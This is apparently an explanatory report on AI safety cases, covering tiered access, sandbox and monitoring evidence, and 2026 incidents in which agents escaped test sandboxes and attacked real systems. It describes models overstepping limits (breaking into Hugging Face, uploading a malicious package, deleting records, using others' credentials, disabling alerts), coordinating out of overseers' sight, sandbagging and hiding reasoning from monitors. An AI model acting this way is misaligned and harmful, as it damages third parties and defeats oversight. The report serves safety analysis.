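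A novice with thousands of dollars to spend can easily afford a $2 verification check. Wybitul expects the check to work mainly as a deterrent and as a record for investigators. The burden on honest users may also be small. Requiring verification for every question about pathogens, a far cruder rule than the one proposed, would affect about 0.85% of queries.

The paper's title claims more than the paper shows. Wybitul calls the scheme a high-level proposal, and nobody had tested software for sorting answers into these risk categories. The scheme ties real names to sensitive questions, and it could shut out researchers in countries that don't issue the right certificates. It makes attacks harder if developers require credentials for answers the model now gives freely. If credentials instead unlock answers the model now refuses, they help honest experts but also anyone who obtains a credential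 dishonestly. Wybitul proposes making the checks strict enough to deter nearly all adversaries, which again relies on the trust-based claim.

### Tiered access in practice

OpenAI's Daybreak programme applies this idea to cybersecurity, with tiers in place of categories of knowledge. It grew out of an earlier scheme that OpenAI widened in April 2026 to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported. By November 2026, OpenAI's help page described these levels:

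| Level | Who can get it | Safeguards | Intended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Standard on all general models; no specialised cyber models | Secure code review and patching |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models; standard on Astra | Sorting reported flaws, analysing malware, checking patches |
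| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses and other organisations | Fewer refusals on Astra too; a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |

As of November, OpenAI had not yet carried out its September plan to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity work to Blue users. Those users still got Astra with its standard safeguards, and OpenAI said it was working on extending their access.

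Individuals who apply for Blue must be adults with a paid plan, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Those who already had access had until 1 October 2026 to meet the security requirements. Approval takes effect only once the user or an administrator turns Daybreak on. Customers may not resell access or build it into products for others, and they may only test systems that they own or have permission to test. OpenAI can check a security key much more easily than it can check whether a customer has permission to test a particular server.

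The vetted group is also growing. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reported that in September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, which it aimed to spend within six months. The programme's purpose is to let more defenders repair more software, but the good behaviour of the early users is weaker evidence about how thousands of new ones will behave.

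Anthropic's argument for Claude Mythos Preview relied mainly on limiting access to a short list of customers. For Claude Fable 5, which it has released to users worldwide, Anthropic instead depends on classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity uses. Anthropic and its partners have also drafted a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, and OpenAI is working on a common rating system with other companies. A shared scale would make it easier to compare companies' robustness claims.

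### What these arguments take for granted

An argument about access holds only while the developer controls the model's weights. Clymer and colleagues support this condition with a single claim, that no outsider seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. That claim is reasonable in a worked example, but a developer with a model worth stealing would need to support it with evidence about its own security.

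Arguments from vetting also depend on the honesty of people besides the person who filled in the application. When OpenAI approves a firm for Daybreak, the firm's administrators choose which employees get access, so OpenAI relies on the firm's judgement of people OpenAI may never have checked.

Stolen accounts are a separate problem because the thief gets an honest customer's good record. Daybreak's physical keys protect well against stolen passwords, but less well against someone who takes over a computer that is already signed in. Red teams can't fully test this risk because they can't legally steal accounts or identities. Clymer and colleagues have experts adjust the estimate to account for illegal methods, so this part of the safety case depends on judgement.

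Another premise of their safety case is that the assistant can raise the risk only by helping novices. Part of the evidence is that the assistant cannot cause large-scale harm autonomously. This is plausible for a chat service without tools, but it would need separate evidence for an agent with Astra's skills and access to live systems.

When safeguards fail, the developer can revoke access. This stops further help but doesn't remove what the attacker has already learned, so it works best against slow attackers. In the invented example, a novice who loses the safeguarded assistant after 30 days has a 1.2% chance of success. If he works unaided for another 30 days, his chance rises to 1.5%, compared with 2.4% if he had kept the assistant.

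Closing a stolen or dishonest account stops further use, but an exploit that the user has already copied keeps working until somebody repairs the software it attacks. If a jailbreak becomes public, the developer can withdraw the model until it has a patch, but this also cuts off honest customers. Revoking access doesn't stop people from using a second model trained on the first one's answers, or weights that the developer has published or lost, because these run on computers that the developer doesn't control.

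## What must be shown to claim that a model cannot act

The overnight repair agent takes no requests from outsiders, so evidence about jailbreaks, bans and identity checks cannot show that it is safe. Its developer has to show that the model won't damage a live server by itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists five claims for this purpose. Value alignment and instruction alignment concern the model's dispositions, and system oversight concerns whether a person or another AI system would stop it in time. The other two, "lack of autonomous capability" and "system architecture", are both claims that the model cannot act, but they need different evidence.

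### Inability and architecture

Lack of autonomous capability is an inability claim, meaning that the model could not carry out a severely harmful task without human direction, whatever tools it had. OpenAI lists no safeguards for this claim, because it depends only on the model's skill. The only tests OpenAI lists are for "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough for something like a major cyberattack. This includes tricking people if the attack requires it.

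The system architecture argument is that a model lacks the opportunity to cause harm, because its output has no channel through which to do damage or because the model cannot keep going long enough to finish. The safeguards are all outside the model. They limit its tools, internet access, credentials such as passwords, files, computing resources, and what it can store from one session to the next. OpenAI lists two kinds of test, red-team attacks on the safeguards and "canary evaluations," in which the model faces simpler, weaker versions of the real controls.

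The two claims need rechecking after different changes. If someone gives the model a new password, the architecture claim needs checking again, but the inability claim should still hold because it already covers a model with every tool and permission. If the developer swaps in a much more skilled model, the inability claim needs new tests, but the new model still has no network connection if the old one had none.

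A sandbox that contains one model may not contain a more skilled successor. Canary evaluations help by testing models against weaker versions of the real controls. If a model begins to defeat the weaker controls, the developer has some warning before it can defeat the real ones, provided that the real controls are harder in the same respects.

A developer who claims that a model cannot do something needs an upper bound on its capability. But OpenAI treats any one-time measurement of a capability as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model. If a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI's policy is to find a testing method that overcomes this or to assume a cautiously high score.

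### What tests of the model alone can miss

In its 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model is unable to scheme, which means to covertly pursue goals that its developer did not intend. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining the case, and published their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

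DeepMind argues that a misaligned model can cause severe harm only if it has both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is roughly a grasp of what it is and what setting it is in. DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real activity, and argues from the results that the model lacks at least one of these abilities. The reviewers called the evaluations thoughtful and praised DeepMind for making them public.

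DeepMind's tests measure a model's abilities, but how much stealth a scheming model needs depends on how closely the company watches it. DeepMind sets the threshold at top human-level stealth because, it argues, ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. Its inability case therefore rests partly on a claim about the model's opportunities, and the reviewers found no worked examples, case studies or data to support that claim.

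They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both accidents happened because faulty code had privileged access to important systems and ordinary checks failed, and neither required stealth.

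These examples are weaker than they look. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were also honest mistakes, and a saboteur would have had to make a harmful change look like one. That takes some stealth, but when a single change is enough, it may take much less than DeepMind assumes.

The reviewers also found no description of the system that the safety case covers. They could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or included its tools, long-term memory and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" extended to all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Chrome. A Gemini agent that drafts memos and one that can push an update to every Android phone could get the same scores on DeepMind's tests.

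### A complete inventory

An architecture claim covers everything the model can reach, so the developer needs a full list of it. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, focuses on three factors outside the model: deployment context, affordances and permissions. For the overnight agent, the context is repair work on a company's live systems. The ability to send email would be an affordance, and a rule that the agent may write only to staff would be a permission.

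An inventory for the overnight agent might look like this.

| What to list | In the overnight repair work | Evidence that the limit holds |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Reading code, running programs | The system rejects calls to any other tool |
| Credentials | Passwords the developer supplied, and any others the agent could find | A search of every file the agent can open; servers reject passwords meant for other users |
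| Connections | The company's network and whatever it leads to | Connections to forbidden addresses fail when testers try them from the agent's own environment |
| Stored state | Notes and files that remain after a run | Inspection of a fresh run finds nothing from earlier ones |
| People and programs that act on the output | Engineers who approve repairs, software that installs them, other agents | Reviewers catch harmful repairs that testers have planted |

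The credentials row includes passwords that nobody meant the agent to have. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that the company's audits found models using other people's credentials to complete tasks. A list of the passwords the developer supplied would have missed those credentials.

The last row is the easiest to forget. Even without a password, the agent can change a live server if an engineer installs a repair it wrote. Its affordance then depends on how carefully the engineer reviews the repair. Suppose testers plant 100 harmful repairs among ordinary ones and engineers reject 90. One harmful repair in ten would still reach the server, so the developer could claim to have reduced the agent's ability to change the server, but not removed it.

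Other AI agents belong in that row too. OpenAI tests whether its agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. If agents do carry out such requests, the inventory for one agent has to include the tools of every agent it can message.

An inventory also goes out of date whenever an employee connects something new. OpenAI requires a new assessment after a significant change in how it deploys a model, if the existing safeguards report no longer reasonably applies. But many small changes could each seem insignificant and together give an agent much more power than it had when OpenAI assessed it.

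Outsiders can seldom check such a list. Third-party evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Such tests can reveal a model's skills but not which passwords are stored in a company's old files. GovAI recommends giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. The evaluators would assess the permissions of internal agents, among other things, and publish reports at least quarterly.

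### Limits that the system enforces

Some limits exist only as sentences in the model's instructions. A model told "Do not use passwords that you find" can still use them unless something enforces the limit, such as a server that rejects those passwords. A developer who relies on the instruction alone is making the instruction-alignment claim and needs evidence about how the model behaves.

A stated limit can fail even when the model is trying to obey. OpenAI disclosed a case in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. Clearer wording might have prevented the mistake, but so would an alert system that the agent could not turn off. The inventory of the agent's affordances should have included the power to disable alerts.

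Evidence that limits on a model are enforced is in one way easier to get than evidence about user access, because a developer can inspect its own sandbox but not the public. Engineers can read the settings and then try the forbidden actions from inside the agent's environment. If a machine has no network hardware, there is no need to assess how well the model can use networks.

Enforcement is also easier to prove when it happens in one place. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can halt further model output in its research work within 35 seconds of a stop order. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so individual research projects don't have to build their own shutdown mechanisms, and one set of tests can cover every project that uses that infrastructure. The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes somebody to notice a problem.

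Developers often use several layers of protection, and the evidence has to show that the layers fail independently. Suppose a sandbox and the network boundary around it each fail in one run in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both fail in one run in 10,000. If a single wrong setting opens both, the figure could be as high as one in 100. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it designed its network controls so that one compromised workload or service would not by itself open a path to the internet. Testers can check a design like this by assuming that one layer has failed and testing whether the next one holds.

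### Training and testing as settings

A claim that a model cannot act is supported only for the settings in which someone has checked it. A developer might carefully check an agent that runs overnight but overlook the model's training, during which it may run code and use tools thousands of times before anyone has measured its capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

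In August 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored all training and other runs in which models used tools. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the most dangerous. It has since required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

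Evidence that a model cannot act is especially weak during training, because the model keeps changing after it is tested. OpenAI admits that safety cases for AI models are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

OpenAI therefore relies on different safeguards at different stages, which it described in November 2026. IT之家 reported further details. The last column of the table is an inference about the evidence needed at each stage.

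| Stage | Main safeguards | Evidence that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training | Sandboxes with no live internet | Tests of isolation in every training environment |
| Use by employees | Alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring | Tests of the model's conduct; how many harmful acts the monitors catch, and how fast |
| Public release | Protections against both misuse and misalignment | All of the evidence for employee use, plus evidence about who can get what from the model |

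Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported the ban on internet access in October, after a series of incidents. The ban makes the architecture claim easier to check because any working connection to the live internet breaks it, whereas a list of permitted websites would require a judgement about each site. But the ban is not evidence that the system enforces it. IT之家 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the misconfiguration in September gave a model limited internet access. The ban also leaves other affordances in place, such as connections to internal systems and researchers who act on the model's results.

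OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it could not rely on sandboxes alone. According to IT之家, OpenAI now isolates training in layers, using sandboxes with restricted permissions, virtual machines, and boundaries around its networks and cloud services.

Once employees connect a model to the internet, Slack and the company's code, the developer can claim only that somebody would stop the model before it did serious harm, not that the model cannot act. The evidence for that claim is largely about how quickly the model would be stopped. In August OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. Together with the 35-second stop, these targets allow about an hour between detection and the halt.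 Knight Capital lost its $460 million in less time than that. The targets may have changed since August, and OpenAI also has safeguards that block some actions outright, but a developer that relies on monitoring has to compare the speed of its response with the speed of the harm.

### Estimating a rate over many runs

In the invented example, the developer runs the agent 100,000 times a year. Suppose it tests 3,000 ordinary runs and sees no harmful act. At the 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or 100 harmful acts a year. To show that it should expect no more than one harmful act a year, at the same confidence level, it would need about 300,000 clean runs, which is three years of normal use.

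OpenAI acknowledges that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect and that nobody can test a model in every possible environment. A developer can get more from the same number of tests by separately estimating how often the model attempts something harmful and how often an attempt succeeds.

Suppose testers make 3,000 deliberate attempts at a forbidden action and the system blocks them all. The success rate per attempt is then probably below one in 1,000. If the model is disposed to make an attempt in one run in 10,000, the expected number of harmful acts is at most

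100,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 0.01 a year.

The first estimate is hard to get right, and if the model in fact makes an attempt in every run, the upper limit goes back to 100 a year. A developer who trusts the sandbox more than the model should therefore also report the result for a model that always tries.

### The model has to try

Account checks are tested against people, and Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer pays its red team a bonus for breaking through. When a sandbox is tested against the model, the developer cannot be sure that the model is trying to break out. In the 3,000 ordinary runs above, a model with the invented one-in-10,000 disposition would make 0.3 attempts on average. It would have a 74% chance of making none, and the developer would then learn nothing about the sandbox from the test.

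Testers can make sure that a person or a model really tries to escape the sandbox. For its oversight claim, OpenAI suggests that red teamers train an adversarial agent or play the agent themselves, and both methods would also work for testing a sandbox. An adversarial agent will make a real attempt, but the extra training may change its skills. A person using the agent's tools will certainly try, but may be slower than the model and miss things it would notice. Testers can also tell the model to try to escape. This takes the least work, but a sandbagging model can defeat the test by deliberately doing poorly.

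Canary evaluations at several levels of difficulty can help show that a model is trying. Suppose a model passes the two easiest controls and fails the next three. It was trying on at least the first two, so its failures on the harder ones are better evidence that the real control would hold. If it fails all five, it might be unable to pass them or might not have tried. This method would not detect a model that passes the easy controls and fails the hard ones on purpose.

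Records from ordinary use have the same weakness. A log of 40 blocked connections shows that something tried to make forbidden connections and that the block worked 40 times. If the log contains no attempts, the block could be perfect or broken. OpenAI also notes that when safeguards block an action, they limit what the company can learn about what the model would have done without them.

### Copies share their faults

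Malicious customers differ in skill and patience, so they mostly succeed or fail separately, although a published jailbreak can help them all. By contrast, copies of one model have the same weights. If they work on similar tasks in the same sandbox and one copy finds a gap, the others may well find it too, even though some randomness in their output keeps them from behaving identically.

When failures cluster, many harmful acts in one year become much more likely, even if the average stays at one a year. If every run fails independently, the chance of ten or more in a year is about one in nine million. If instead a shared fault appears in one year out of 100 and causes 100 harmful acts at once, the average is still one a year, but the chance of ten or more is one in 100.

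Shared faults also make tests less informative. Let *n* be the number of test runs and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of any two of them. The runs are then worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With 1,000 runs and an invented correlation of 0.1, the result is about 10. Adding runs barely helps, because with that correlation the total can never exceed 10. It helps much more to vary the conditions. If testers instead built 20 sandboxes separately, so that only runs in the same sandbox were correlated, and made 50 runs in each, the same 1,000 runs would be worth about 170 independent ones. The developer would also have to deploy sandboxes like the 20 it tested, since a single faulty one in daily use would still expose every copy inside it.

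Shared weights have one advantage for the developer, since a single repair to the model or its sandbox protects against every copy, whereas banning one of 100 malicious customers leaves the other 99 in place.

The same problem can affect the monitors. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If the monitor is a copy or a close relative of the agent it watches, it may misjudge the same actions. For example, if the agent deletes a log because it misclassifies the deletion as harmless, the monitor might make the same mistake. Testing the monitor on planted examples written by people could then overstate how well it works, so the developer should also measure how often it misses harmful acts produced by copies of the agent.

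## Models withheld from the public that can still act

A developer might keep a dangerous model to itself, believing that an unreleased model poses no risk and hoping to avoid much of the work of testing sandboxes and monitors. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, described a serious debate in late 2026 at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere over whether it would be safer to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only internally. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models.

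### The argument from non-release

The argument has three premises:

1. A model causes harm only when a malicious person uses it.
2. Malicious people can use a model only if its developer has released it to the public.
3. The developer has not released this model.

If all three were true, the model would cause no harm. But each one has problems.

Model release is often a matter of degree. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public but gave it to a group of cybersecurity partners, so it had users outside the company from the start.

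Malicious people also don't need a public release if they work for the developer or can steal the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats. This doesn't show that any contractor misused a model, but a contractor who wanted to would have faced one fewer obstacle than a member of the public.

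The most serious mistake is assuming that harm requires a malicious user, because this leaves out harm from misalignment, such as what the overnight repair agent could do with its passwords.

Withholding a model from the public supports the narrower conclusion that outsiders cannot misuse it through a public account. This is a large benefit. In the invented example with a million customers, closing the public service would prevent the two attacks a year by users, but not the one harmful act by the agents.

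If the developer ran three times as many agents on the freed computers, the expected total would return to three incidents a year. The same would happen if it dropped safeguards until the chance of nobody stopping a harmful act rose from one in five to three in five.

A company that decides model by model what to release will also tend to withhold the models that worry it most. Mills's sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. The sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't check their claims. If the claims are true, developers would be applying the argument from non-release to the models most likely to act harmfully on their own.

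The best reason to withhold a model is that the developer keeps control of every copy. It can stop, retrain or delete them all, which it can't do once the weights are public, but it has to notice that something is wrong first.

### Three cases from 2026

Three cases from 2026 show what a model can do without a malicious user. All three happened in cybersecurity evaluations, where testers measure a model's skill by giving it hacking tasks. Testers often switch off the safeguards that would make the public version refuse these tasks.

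| Case | Who was running the model | What they believed it could reach | What it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | OpenAI | An isolated test environment | The internet, including Hugging Face's systems |
| Four incidents with Claude models | Anthropic and an evaluation partner | A simulation without internet access | The live internet |
| Claude Mythos 5 at the UK AI Security Institute | The institute's researchers | The live internet | The live internet |

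In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox and, more than a day later, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the breach to an unreleased model. The model was not Astra, which OpenAI says had no part in the attack. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

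OpenAI controlled every copy but did not learn of the attack until a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). It then paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed its workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026 and a longer assessment, which added a fourth incident, in September. All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target's machine. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access. Open Magazine's *Claude Found the Internet* reports that Anthropic and its partner, Irregular, believed this too, but a misconfiguration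 had left the connection open.

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which people install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
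- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It stopped when it recognised that the environment was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

The four incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million of them for review by Claude, which found no other case as serious. Because this search relied on Claude to judge other Claude models, a shared blind spot could have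 hidden other cases.

The UK AI Security Institute reported its own case on 4 August. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet and, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms, had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The model then took a series of unauthorised actions online. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the model did not escape its sandbox, and the institute found no resulting harm in the real world. The model therefore misbehaved within the access its testers had given it.

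### What a replay can prove

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tested it on a recording of the agents' activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in this test, the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

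The replay shows that the agents in July left enough evidence for a monitor to raise an alarm early, so OpenAI probably missed the attack because it wasn't monitoring those runs closely enough. Even a response that took a whole day, instead of the hour or so that OpenAI's targets allow, would have come in time.

The replay tells us much less about the next attack. OpenAI built the expanded system after the incident, when it already knew what such an attack looked like. Because the replay used a recording, it couldn't show whether pausing some of the agents in July might have changed what the others did. It also did not test whether a person would have read the alert promptly and believed it.

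Catching one attack is also very little evidence about the monitor's detection rate. If the monitor catches a share *p* of attacks like this one, its chance of catching any one such attack is *p*, so a single catch rules out only values of *p* below 5% at the 95% confidence level.

OpenAI has one test that is better because it involved people and a live run. When a model in training reached the internet in September, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. Two successes out of two would rule out values of *p* below about 22%. Even that bound is generous, because the count might leave out escapes that the monitor missed.

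The speed of the attack also matters. A more capable group of agents might do in one hour what took these agents more than 30, and OpenAI's response time would then use up most of the margin.

Anthropic tested its own monitors on its three main incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. The classifiers that block dangerous autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have stopped two of the three. Another set of monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or produce a cover story. If so, a monitor that did well on the July recording could do badly on a newer model.

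OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This tests containment better than a replay does because the models can find routes that nobody has recorded, but it depends on the models really trying.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that, based on its tests, it believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, customers were using better-protected models than the one OpenAI was testing in private. Anthropic likewise ran its tests without the cybersecurity safeguards of its released models, and says those safeguards would have added a layer of defence.

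Capability tests have to use a version of the model with fewer safeguards. Because this withheld version has the same skills as the safeguarded one, it can be the most dangerous version a company has.

### Misconfiguration or misalignment

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. Claude had regularly written that it was in a simulation, and the company took this to be what the model believed. McKerchar took a similar view in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a commentary for the security company Sophos. He had called the OpenAI breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story", and he thought the lessons of Anthropic's incidents were the same. On this view, developers mostly need to do what security engineers have done for decades, starting with properly isolating test machines.

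There are good reasons for this reading. Anthropic had told the models something false, and none of the instructions specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

In September, however, Anthropic withdrew part of its July account, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment as well as the misconfiguration. One is biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

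Anthropic's evidence against Mythos 5 comes mainly from resampling. Researchers restarted the model at a chosen point in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was not a simulation, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behavior changed little. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The researchers also showed individual results from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to read the results as signs of a real system. In follow-up questioning, the model was more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it no outside observer would see its answers. Studies of the model's internal activity pointed weakly in the same direction.

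Of the other two models that Anthropic examined closely, Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a legitimate target. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped when it discovered its mistake, but this may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

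Opus 4.7's error about its target looks partly like a mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense, in which a system causes harm unknowingly. Mythos 5's behavior looks more like misalignment. Shah and colleagues define what a model knows broadly enough to include learned biases, so a habit of explaining away signs of real harm would probably count as knowledge.

Proper network isolation would have prevented all four incidents, whichever model was running. The choice of model still made a large difference when the network was open. In a simulated exercise modelled on the incidents, with no solution inside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The misconfiguration can't explain that difference, because it was the same for every model.

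The UK institute's case is harder still to explain as a misconfiguration, because its researchers had opened the connection on purpose.

The 30% figure is difficult to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Attacking a simulation harms nobody, but a model that would call any environment a simulation is dangerous. The exercise can't show whether these models would also call a real environment simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about applying its results to the real world.

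Even so, these rates are a better guide to the next misconfiguration than the overall record. In its July search, Anthropic found six harmful runs among roughly 141,000, or about one in 23,500, but most of the 141,000 probably did not combine an open connection with a task that the model couldn't solve. If a developer ran one of the newer models ten times in conditions like those of the exercise, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one harmful action would be about 97%. Anthropic has improved its models, but not enough to make up for an open connection.

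Anthropic found that the Claude models never deviated from trying to solve their exercises, never tried to hide evidence of their actions, and never coordinated with other agents. Their actions therefore don't show that they had aims of their own, but they still acted harmfully against their developer's intentions, which is enough for misalignment. The OpenAI incident raises more concern about independent aims because hundreds of agents coordinated, although METR's account of the motive also connects that attack to the test.

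Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the exercise's scope. It has since added such a test and expects that other gaps remain.

### When safeguards fall due

Safeguards added at release come too late if a model can do harm before then. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before deployment for models at the High threshold. For the most dangerous models, those at the Critical threshold, it also requires them during development, "irrespective of deployment plans".

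*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal deployment. It also pointed out that only the cybersecurity category triggered safeguards against misalignment. A model that reached High in biology alone would therefore not trigger safeguards against its own misconduct inside the company. The commentary also noted that OpenAI generally did not state how certain it had to be that a safeguard worked.

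A developer would also need strong containment before it knew which of these thresholds its model had reached. Developers learn this by testing a model's capabilities, and all of the 2026 cases above happened during such tests. OpenAI had designated no model Critical before Astra, so the requirement for safeguards during development did not yet apply to the model that attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI acted before it was certain that Astra had Critical capabilities. On 7 August, more than three weeks before it made the Critical designation, it said it could not rule them out. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security controls, and on 18 August a significant number of Astra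 training and testing workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

OpenAI has since adopted safety practices that go beyond its written framework. In September it was working on a separate framework for safety documentation during training, and by November it required a safety review before a model could move from one stage to the next. As of late November 2026, it does not appear to have published a replacement for the 2025 framework. Until it does, some of its strictest commitments exist only in blog posts, and it could relax them without amending its main policy on severe risks.

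In its 2026 risk reporting, Anthropic described one of its main threats as a model "with access to powerful affordances within an organization" that uses them to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions. This definition doesn't mention release, so it covers both an unreleased model on Anthropic's own network and a public model at a customer's firm.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage from internal and external use of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. A low rating for internal use needs evidence about what staff and software would notice. A later Anthropic risk report lists measures including informal monitoring by staff, automatic review of Claude Code sessions after the fact, and monitoring of proposed code changes. Review after the fact can limit further damage,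 but it can't undo an action that has already reached an outside system.

By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Axios also reported that Anthropic had an internal model, Model 2, that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5 and that it did not plan to release. Anthropic evidently did not think the risk was falling, even though it was withholding its most capable model.

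California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, also covers internal use. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The Act requires developers to follow their published framework but lets them choose their own capability thresholds, so it doesn't set the point at which a particular safeguard is required.

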